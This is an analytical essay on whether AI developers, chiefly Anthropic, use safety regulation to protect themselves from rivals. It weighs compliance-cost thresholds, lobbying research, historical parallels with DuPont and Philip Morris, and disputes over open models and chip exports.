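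Investors disagree about whether the rules AI companies ask for protect those companies. In August 2026 Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Sacks was comparing any new AI regulator to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers, and said it would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Reid Hoffman, another investor, defended Anthropic in autumn 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

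Many of the accusers have interests of their own, though they may still be right. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Meta released the weights of many of its models while LeCun worked there. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of accusations of capture that seem to serve the company making them.

Amodei (2025) first replied in full a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups when tens of thousands of them are its customers. This is a good answer for startups that build products on Claude, but startups that train their own frontier models compete with Anthropic.

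In August 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's motives, but they can read the laws it supported and see whom they burden.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the public interest

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few companies, which can organise to get it, but costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting. Stigler thought established companies especially wanted rules that kept out new ones. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why such rules often have sincere supporters too. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their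 legal competitors for the day. Politicians could use the Baptists' moral argument to justify a rule that helped the bootleggers. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's argument to AI. It worries that safety advocates lead lawmakers to concentrate on possible harms, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the rules in their own interests.

Anthropic could be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, supporting a rule on principle while also profiting from it. But a rule that benefits its sponsor is not necessarily a bad rule. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a law that made Anthropic richer and everyone safer would not be capture. The accusation therefore depends on how a rule would help the company and whether it would harm the public.

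### Costs that weigh more on smaller rivals

In the 1980s the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then have to charge more or leave the market, and the company can gain more in sales than it spends on complying.

If a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for staff, tests and lawyers, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 1 per cent of its revenue on compliance. A company with $68 billion, slightly more than the $65 billion annual pace that Kahn reported for Anthropic in August 2026, spends less than 0.01 per cent. The smaller company's share is 136 times as large. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this argument about compulsory testing, which it says only "deep-pocketed companies such as Anthropic" could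 afford. Reason similarly argues that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other rich incumbents, because new companies could not afford to comply.

SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties, which weakens the argument that compliance costs protect large AI companies from smaller rivals. If the law covered everyone, a startup with $10 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on complying. A company just large enough to have all the duties would spend about 1 per cent of its revenue. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

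Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He writes that the law "completely" exempts companies below the threshold, which is a slight overstatement because smaller frontier developers still have some basic duties. He also says Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. But in its public letter of July 2024, the company accepted the $100 million threshold for new models and asked for a higher one only for fine-tuned models.

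Other rules apply to smaller companies. The table applies the same hypothetical $5 million cost to the smallest developer that each rule would cover in full.

| Rule | Smallest developer with the main duties | What $5 million would be | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | $500 million in revenue | 1% of revenue | Supported both |
| Anthropic's federal framework of June 2026 | $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | 1% of revenue, or 0.5% of research spending | Wrote it |
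| California's SB 1047, vetoed | One model costing $100 million to train | 5% of training cost | Cautiously favourable once amended |
| California's AB 1, introduced in December 2026 | $100 million in frontier research spending | 5% of research spending | None stated |
| EU AI Act | One model above 10²⁵ operations, costing perhaps $50 million | 10% of training cost | Signed the code of practice |

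The percentages are only roughly comparable, because they measure different things and a stricter law would cost more than a lenient one. Still, a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would ask for low thresholds, and Anthropic's proposal has some of the highest. The European rule is the hardest on small developers, and large American companies mostly lobbied to weaken it.

There are few reliable figures for the cost of complying with AI rules. AEI calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable", and its writer instead asked chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours of work required. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI product, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Those figures apply to products such as recruitment software, not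 frontier models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for SB 53. Compliance probably costs a large developer less than $5 million a year, because it can meet part of the law's requirements with documents it already publishes.

Companies just above a threshold have the most reason to complain. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full duties at once, with far fewer lawyers and safety staff than Google. Losing one per cent of revenue is unlikely to ruin a company that can pay for a frontier training run. A delayed release could do more damage, because a small developer may have only one important product, while a large one can sell its older models during the delay.

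A rule may leave the public better off even if complying with it favours large companies. Kahn points out that restaurant chains can meet food-safety rules more easily than a family restaurant, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and few people would want to abolish the rules. The comparison is a little generous to AI rules, since opening a restaurant costs much less than training a frontier model. But the high cost of training therefore keeps out far more competitors than a $5 million compliance bill would.

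### Rules that copy what a company already does

A company can also gain from a law that requires what it already does, because it spends almost nothing to comply while rivals with different practices have to change. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their own practices into law to avoid new spending while forcing "competitors … to be operating at that level".

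SB 53 fits this description fairly well. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by including the information in a system card, a document that Anthropic and other large developers already publish with their new models.

The advantage is small, though, because a rival can comply by publishing a short, vague safety framework, as xAI has done. Any company that does lose is likely to be a large competitor that neglected safety, and the startups Sacks refers to are mostly exempt.

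A company's motives are also hard to judge, because one that wants to inconvenience its rivals will ask for the same law as a careful one that does not want careless rivals to undercut it. The public gains in either case if the required precautions work.

Requests that go beyond a company's existing practice are better evidence of its motives. The waiting period Anthropic wants in federal law is several times as long as its own voluntary one. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a bill whose July 2026 version required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

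Delaying a model's release can be expensive. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts six months, a one-month delay removes a sixth of it, but only if competitors aren't delayed too. If the law delays every company by a month, each still gets its six months, starting a month later.

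Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic depends on its design. Amodei says he wants to slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up, which would hurt Anthropic and help its challengers. A rule that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve the existing ranking, which would suit Anthropic because its models topped most independent benchmarks in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). How a bill treats companies that are catching up would be a good test of what Amodei wrote.

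### Weak rules that keep out strong ones

Regulation can protect large companies more simply, by being too weak to constrain them much. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $500 million a year, mostly in delayed releases, while a weak one would cost $5 million a year. If passing the weak law postpones the strict one by two years, the developer saves $990 million. These figures are also invented, but they show why a company might care more about avoiding strict rules than about burdening a few startups.

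Experts on AI policy mostly worry about weak rules. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and promised them anonymity. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked what regulation should achieve, what the industry wanted and how it influenced officials, then sorted the answers into categories.

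Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three interviews dealt with companies using AI policy to affect competition. The experts most often described companies setting the agenda (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

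The sample is small, and the experts spoke before any American law on frontier developers had passed. One argued that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful, but Anthropic's now are. Another said that such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, an argument that holds up better today.

Newer work also finds companies mostly arguing against regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies and governments can undermine regulation, and reports 249 examples of them in 100 news articles. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles dated from four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South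 Korea and France. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it harms the national interest.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that counting examples in news stories does not show how often capture happens. Reporters are also more likely to write about a company fighting a rule than one quietly accepting it. But the result agrees with *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. That paper is sceptical of a central AI regulator for other reasons.

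The laws support this version of the accusation more than they support Sacks's, because New York's governor and later OpenAI each responded to a stricter bill by proposing to copy another state's milder law.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It helped weaken SB 1047, and its leaked federal draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. But it also fought the ban on state laws in 2025 and supported stricter testing in Massachusetts. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Anthropic for asking for transparency first and binding rules later, even though Amodei himself says the danger may be very near. This is almost the opposite of Sacks's criticism, since it accuses Anthropic of asking for too little. The charge was fairer before June 2026, when Amodei began asking for compulsory tests and power to block releases.

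### Officials who depend on the companies

A regulator that cannot understand an AI model without the developer's help may gradually adopt the developer's view of what is dangerous and what is reasonable. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel says regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more. He warns that relying on companies for knowledge creates conditions "ripe for informational capture".

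*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of this, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. When an American agency plans a rule or asks for advice, anyone can send it comments. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests related to AI and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials in this way, their comments should have contained more technical evidence than other people's.

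Among public comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, advocacy groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Companies mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that represent them cited more than three times as many legal sources as the companies did. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, which was not unusual. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone.

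Companies also lobby through private meetings, congressional testimony and draft bills. A company may cite few sources because officials already accept its word. If only Anthropic has tested one of its unreleased models, a university has no test results of its own to cite in response.

The rules leave officials heavily dependent on developers. Under SB 53, companies write their own summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the state has no power to send in its own testers. Companies also hire experts who advise the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from California's working group to Anthropic, as its first chief global affairs officer. A regulator whose best people can expect such offers has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he favoured Anthropic beforehand.

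Independent evaluators would reduce this dependence, unless they also came to depend on the companies. Wei and colleagues list this as capture of a private regulator. An evaluator that the government chose and paid would be safer, provided the government could afford to hire people who understand the models.

### Developers who cannot recall their models

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint about these rules than most startups do. SB 53 places little extra burden on them, since it mainly requires disclosure and applies to open and closed models alike. Rules that can block a release are a more serious problem for them.

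Suppose two companies build equally capable models that, without safeguards, could help someone make a dangerous virus. One company keeps its model on its own servers, where it can filter requests, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. The other publishes its model's weights, so anyone can train the safeguards away, and the company cannot take back the copies. An evaluator who applies the same standard to both might reasonably approve the closed model and reject the open one. The standard would be neutral, and the risk might justify it, but it would still give the closed company the market.

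This dispute became very public in July 2026. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come close to American frontier models at a lower price, according to Quartz (2026), and some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open models. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer that had not. Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its closed-model business.

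Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never asked for such a ban. He wrote that less capable open models were "a public good" and that criminals and hostile governments would ignore a rule for American businesses. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. He wanted compulsory tests only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

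Amodei's rejection of the ban is fairly strong evidence against the crudest form of the accusation, because a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But the tests he prefers could still keep the most capable open models off the market, as in the virus example. Whether that protects the public or only Anthropic depends on how dangerous the models are, which the tests are supposed to measure. The evaluator's independence therefore matters even more to open developers than to closed ones.

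The other companies had interests too. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Google and OpenAI could sign a letter without giving up their closed products. Researchers' worries are less commercial. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones.

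Two of Anthropic's other requests protect its business more clearly than any safety law it has supported. It wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on companies that train their models on the outputs of stronger models. Both would slow the Chinese developers that undercut its prices. Amodei defends them on national security grounds and says Anthropic has given up considerable revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Anthropic could easily have both commercial and security motives.

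### DuPont and the ozone layer

Other companies have asked for regulation of their own products, and enough time has passed to see who benefited. In the 1980s the American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for years and called the science uncertain, but in September 1986 it supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to reduce CFCs, and they soon strengthened it to phase them out.

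DuPont had commercial reasons for the change. CFCs were cheap and brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, while the substitutes it was developing would sell at higher prices and were harder for small producers to make. But customers would not pay more for the substitutes while CFCs were available. American producers also feared that the United States would act alone and leave their European competitors unregulated, so a treaty suited them better than a national law.

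The public gained much more than DuPont did. Countries stopped nearly all production of CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well. DuPont's support probably made the treaty easier to pass, but governments were already negotiating, and new evidence about the ozone hole over Antarctica had made the danger hard to deny.

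### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when it began supporting federal regulation around 2000. Its main rivals opposed the idea. In 2009 Congress passed a law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, with support from Philip Morris and anti-smoking groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

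They had a point, because the law restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than the most famous one does. It also generally required the FDA's permission for new tobacco products but let those already on sale by February 2007 stay. Philip Morris got a more predictable market and a guarantee that its main product would remain legal, since the law forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes altogether or reduce their nicotine to zero.

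The public also gained something. The law banned most flavoured cigarettes, though not menthol, and stopped companies from calling cigarettes "light" or "mild". The Congressional Budget Office predicted that within ten years the law would reduce smoking by 11 per cent among young people and 2 per cent among adults. Smoking among American teenagers has since fallen much further, but higher taxes and the spread of e-cigarettes probably explain much of this.

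Companies can profit from both good and bad rules, so profit alone doesn't show which kind a rule is. DuPont supported and profited from the Montreal Protocol, which eliminated CFCs. Philip Morris supported and profited from the 2009 US tobacco law, which left cigarettes on sale and made it harder to introduce competing products.

The AI laws that have passed do not protect existing products as the tobacco law did. An exemption for older models would be worth little anyway, because developers replace their best models within months. The laws also place the heaviest duties on the largest companies rather than on newcomers. The tobacco law's limit on the FDA's power is a closer parallel. Philip Morris accepted a regulator that could not ban cigarettes, and the federal law in Anthropic's leaked draft would have prevented states from suspending a dangerous model and left that power to a federal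 judge.

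## What the cases show about influence

A company that benefits from an AI safety rule did not necessarily help bring it about. The table rates the evidence that each developer influenced the outcome. "Strong" means the timing, the wording and the lawmaker's own statements all point to the developer. "Some" means at least one does, but other explanations are about as good. "Weak" covers everything else, including requests that failed.

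| Case | What the developer wanted | What happened | Who opposed it | Other causes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licences, 2023 | OpenAI: a licensing agency | Voluntary pledges, no law | IBM; later OpenAI itself | Congress rarely regulates technology | Weak |
| EU AI Act, 2022 | OpenAI: no automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | A separate category with its own duties | Digital rights groups | Google and Microsoft wanted the same; ChatGPT's success | Some |
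| EU AI Act, 2023 | Mistral: rules for products, not models | Binding duties, with a high threshold and open-source exemptions | European Parliament | French and German industrial policy | Some |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Anthropic: compulsory safety frameworks | The code requires them | Meta | The Act already required risk management | Weak |
| SB 1047's wording | Anthropic: fewer penalties before harm | Lawmakers met about half its requests | Some safety advocates | Trade groups sought several of the same changes | Strong |
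| SB 1047's fate | Anthropic: cautious support | Veto | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Newsom's own objections | Weak |
| SB 53 | Anthropic: a disclosure law | Newsom signed it | Trade groups | The expert working group; the governor's office | Weak |
| Ten-year ban on state laws | Anthropic: no ban | The Senate removed it | OpenAI, Meta and investors | Republican senators, governors and attorneys general | Weak |
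| New York's RAISE Act | Anthropic's Jack Clark: lower fines, narrower scope | The governor rewrote it | The bill's sponsors | Other companies' lobbying; SB 53 as a model | Weak |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Anthropic and OpenAI: a law with yearly audits | The governor signed it | TechNet | Nearly every legislator voted for it | Some |
| Massachusetts, 2026 | Anthropic: frequent outside evaluations | No law yet | OpenAI, Google | None yet | Weak |
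| Federal law, 2026 | Anthropic: compulsory tests and blocking power | Several bills, no law | Supporters of light regulation | The summer's accidents; other advocates | Weak |

The only strong rating is for influence on the wording of SB 1047, which never became law. But the ratings partly depend on how much public evidence there is for each case. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is public, while the California Senate withheld its correspondence about SB 53. Anthropic could have had just as much influence in 2025 and still have received a lower rating.

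### What lobbying usually achieves

Famous lobbying campaigns are a poor guide to ordinary ones, because people remember the campaigns that worked. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by choosing cases at random. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the busiest most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of clinical social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

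Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after the first two years and on six in ten after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large.

Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent. One reason is that a rich side tends to attract rich opponents. One side had a very large advantage on only 19 issues. The side seeking change had that advantage on twelve of them and got some change on five, roughly the same rate as for all 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had it on the other seven and won six. Money therefore seems more useful for preventing change than for causing it.

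Allies in government helped somewhat more, particularly committee leaders and senior officials in departments, though even this link was weak.

These results make the defeat of the ten-year ban weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic was defending existing policy, which usually survives, and its side's smaller budget was not much of a handicap. The results apply less well to the state laws because Baumgartner and colleagues studied Washington, where power is often divided. In California, New York and Illinois, one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, so existing policy is probably easier to change.

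Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if they rarely win through money or argument. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this with a model in which lobbyists mainly give their allies free help. A legislator cares about many issues but has few staff. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and draft text makes it easier for the legislator to work on one of those issues. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but a bill on that issue advances further than it otherwise would.

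This model describes part of Anthropic's work well. Scott Wiener already wanted to regulate frontier AI when Anthropic gave him technical help on SB 53, and some congressional offices asked for the text that later leaked. The model also explains why such influence is hard to detect, since the ally would have supported the bill anyway. But it fits SB 1047 less well, because Anthropic offered its support in return for changes Wiener had not originally wanted, which is closer to a bargain.

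### When business loses in Brussels

Companies do worse at lobbying in the EU than their reputation suggests. In *Interest group success in the European Union* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall examined 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed Commission officials and identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 lobbying positions, 651 of them from businesses.

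For each issue, the officials placed everyone's preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the final outcome and the "reversion point", where policy would be if no new law passed. An actor's success is its distance from the reversion point minus its distance from the outcome:

success = |preferred policy − reversion point| − |preferred policy − outcome|

One issue was how much to reduce tyre noise. Manufacturers wanted no reduction (0), which was also the reversion point, and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The outcome was 75. The manufacturers therefore scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

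Among business actors, 39 per cent gained by more than five points, compared with 65 per cent of citizen groups. On average, business actors lost 1.8 points and citizen groups gained 25.2. Dür and colleagues argue that the Commission mostly proposes regulation that companies dislike, and only when it is likely to pass. Companies did better when there was little conflict over an issue or when the European Parliament had only an advisory role. The AI Act caused much conflict and Parliament had full powers, so it is not surprising that the developers ended up with binding duties.

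The researchers warn that success is not the same as influence, because an actor may get what it wants by luck. Suppose Mistral wanted the AI Act to have no binding rules for models (0), and its lobbying moved the outcome from 80 to 60. Its success score would be −60, even though it had moved the law by 20 points. A company that wanted 60 all along and did nothing would score +60. Anthropic's warm support for the code of practice may be closer to the second case.

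### Studies of AI lobbying

Research on AI lobbying has so far documented what companies do more than what they achieve. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count includes people working on self-driving vehicles and data centres. If Baumgartner and colleagues are right about competition, having this many lobbyists makes it harder for any one company to get the policy it wants.

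*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines an earlier stage of policymaking, through six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, starting with the one where Altman asked for licences. It looks for industry assumptions about technology and the public interest that dominated the discussion. A company that shapes how senators think about AI may not need to seek changes to their bills later. The table above cannot measure this kind of influence because it starts with specific requests.

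Treating an official's mention of a company as evidence of influence can also be misleading. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, partly to protect themselves in court. Wiener's statement that he took Anthropic's concerns into account would be weak evidence on its own, but it is convincing because the bill's text also changed.

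### Do developers change the wording more than the fate of a bill?

In the American and European cases, developers have had more visible effects on what a bill contains than on whether it passes. A California bill on disclosing training data also became law, but with changes. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, industry objections led to exemptions, such as one for AI that operates aircraft, and to a provision that lets developers report the amount of data in general ranges.

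A legislator can change a clause without giving up the bill, so small concessions are an easy way to reduce opposition. But lobbying may also seem to affect clauses more than votes or vetoes partly because its effect on clauses is easier to trace. A changed clause can be compared with a company's letter, while a vote or veto has many causes and can't be checked in the same way.

Anthropic's role in SB 1047 is the best example of this pattern, since the company changed much of the text but could not save the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta fit the pattern worst, because they took less part in rewriting the bill but their opposition may well have helped to defeat it.

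### Is blocking easier than passing?

A bill must pass every stage to become law, so an opponent needs to stop it only once. If there are five stages and the bill has an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each, its overall chance is about 33 per cent. A supporter who guarantees passage at one stage raises this to 41 per cent, but an opponent who halves the chance at one stage lowers it to 16 per cent.

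Congress has passed neither a licensing law nor a ban on state AI laws, so both supporters and opponents of regulation have found it easier to block proposals there than to pass them.

Opponents of safety rules could not always block them, and the EU's AI Act is the clearest example. Mistral had the support of France, Germany and Italy, three of the EU's largest countries, and still could not prevent binding duties for the most capable models. In the US states, trade groups failed to stop SB 53 a year after SB 1047's veto, and TechNet failed to persuade any member of the Illinois House. Blocking a rule is easier where many people can stop it, and much harder where one party or institution is determined to pass it. Opponents did better at removing particular provisions, such as the audits in California and New York.

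### Does a bill need a neutral company?

In his December post, as translated by 凤凰网, Amodei theorizes that a bill needs at least one large AI company to support it or stay neutral. The two cases he gives, SB 1047 and SB 53, fit this theory. So do the laws in New York and Illinois, which OpenAI supported by the time the governors signed them.

But this is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of six large companies has a 30 per cent chance of being neutral on any given bill. If they decide independently, at least one will be neutral 88 per cent of the time, so nearly every bill that passes will seem to support the theory. Their decisions are in fact related, as their shared dislike of SB 1047 showed, but the point still holds if they often disagree.

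A bill's prospects may also influence a company's position, since a company that expects a bill to pass has good reason to stop fighting it and ask for small changes instead. It is also unclear what counts as neutral. Google took no public position on SB 53, but trade groups that represented it opposed the bill.

The AI Act again fits the theory worst because it passed despite the large developers' lobbying, though OpenAI said it supported a separate category for the most powerful models. In the United States, the theory fits governors better than legislatures. Legislatures passed both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act without the support of the largest companies, but the governor of each state then objected to the bill.

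Massachusetts may provide a better test, because Anthropic, now a large company itself, supports a proposal there that OpenAI and Google oppose. If one large company's support is enough to overcome the others' opposition, the proposal has a good chance of passing. But Amodei's theory is only that such support is necessary, so a defeat would not refute it.

### Controls on chip exports

Anthropic has also asked for tighter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Here it faced a single powerful opponent, Nvidia, which makes most of those chips.

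In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted to strengthen parts of it, while Nvidia argued that it would help foreign competitors. The Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April, withdrew the Biden rule in May, and reversed the H20 restriction in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

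By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had not got the bills it wanted to restrain China's AI development, and Amodei was still asking Congress for them.

Nvidia's 2025 lobbying budget exceeded Anthropic's by less than $2 million, a difference that probably mattered little. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could make his case directly to Trump, who could change the policy without asking Congress. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that defenders of existing policy are more likely to lose when the administration wants change. It also shows that blocking a change is not always easy. Anthropic could look for a few doubtful senators when Congress considered the ban on state laws, but the H200 decision didn't require a Senate vote.

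The Chinese government may have done more than Anthropic to limit the sales in 2025, because it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

### What the advocacy cost Anthropic

The financial cost is the easiest to measure and probably the least important. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action came to about 0.06 per cent of the annualised revenue that Kahn reported for the company in August 2026.

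Anthropic also lost goodwill among people who wanted strong regulation. After its draft federal bill leaked, Mowshowitz wrote that the company seemed willing to accept a compromise he would reject even if its terms were good. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that Anthropic's leaders talked sensibly about legislation but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei wrote his December post in reply to Bullock.

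Amodei's reply then annoyed a different audience. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), it had nearly 1.9 million views within about a day. Many critics asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws, and some thought he wanted to suppress open models. Amodei had meant to show how hard Anthropic had worked for regulation, but the details made the company look more powerful to people who already distrusted it. A week earlier, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) had reported that his latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

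The most serious downside of lobbying may be hostility from the federal government. Amodei says that parts of the government have treated Anthropic badly partly because it pushes for regulation and is willing to fight. There is some evidence for this. White House staff were reportedly angry in May 2025 about Anthropic's lobbying against the ban on state laws, well before the company's dispute with the Pentagon peaked. The Decoder also links David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture to Anthropic's support for SB 53.

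However, officials had other complaints. Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes, and the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's hacking abilities gave officials a security reason to act. An official with several reasons to dislike a company can publicly give whichever one sounds best. Amodei also has a motive to favor the explanation that makes Anthropic look principled.

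There is no company that lobbied for regulation as Anthropic did but had no dispute with the Pentagon, so it is hard to test whether lobbying led to the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI is a partial comparison. It had asked for federal relief from state laws, and its president helped fund the campaign for light regulation, yet officials also made it delay the full release of a model. Supporting the administration's position on state laws therefore did not fully protect OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic might have faced some restrictions in 2026 even if it had never lobbied for safety rules.

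White House hostility could also have weakened Anthropic's other lobbying. In 2025, Anthropic was asking the administration for tighter chip controls while fighting it over state laws, and Nvidia had no such dispute to weaken its case. Trump had trade and diplomatic reasons to loosen the controls anyway, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have done any better if it had been friendlier to the administration.
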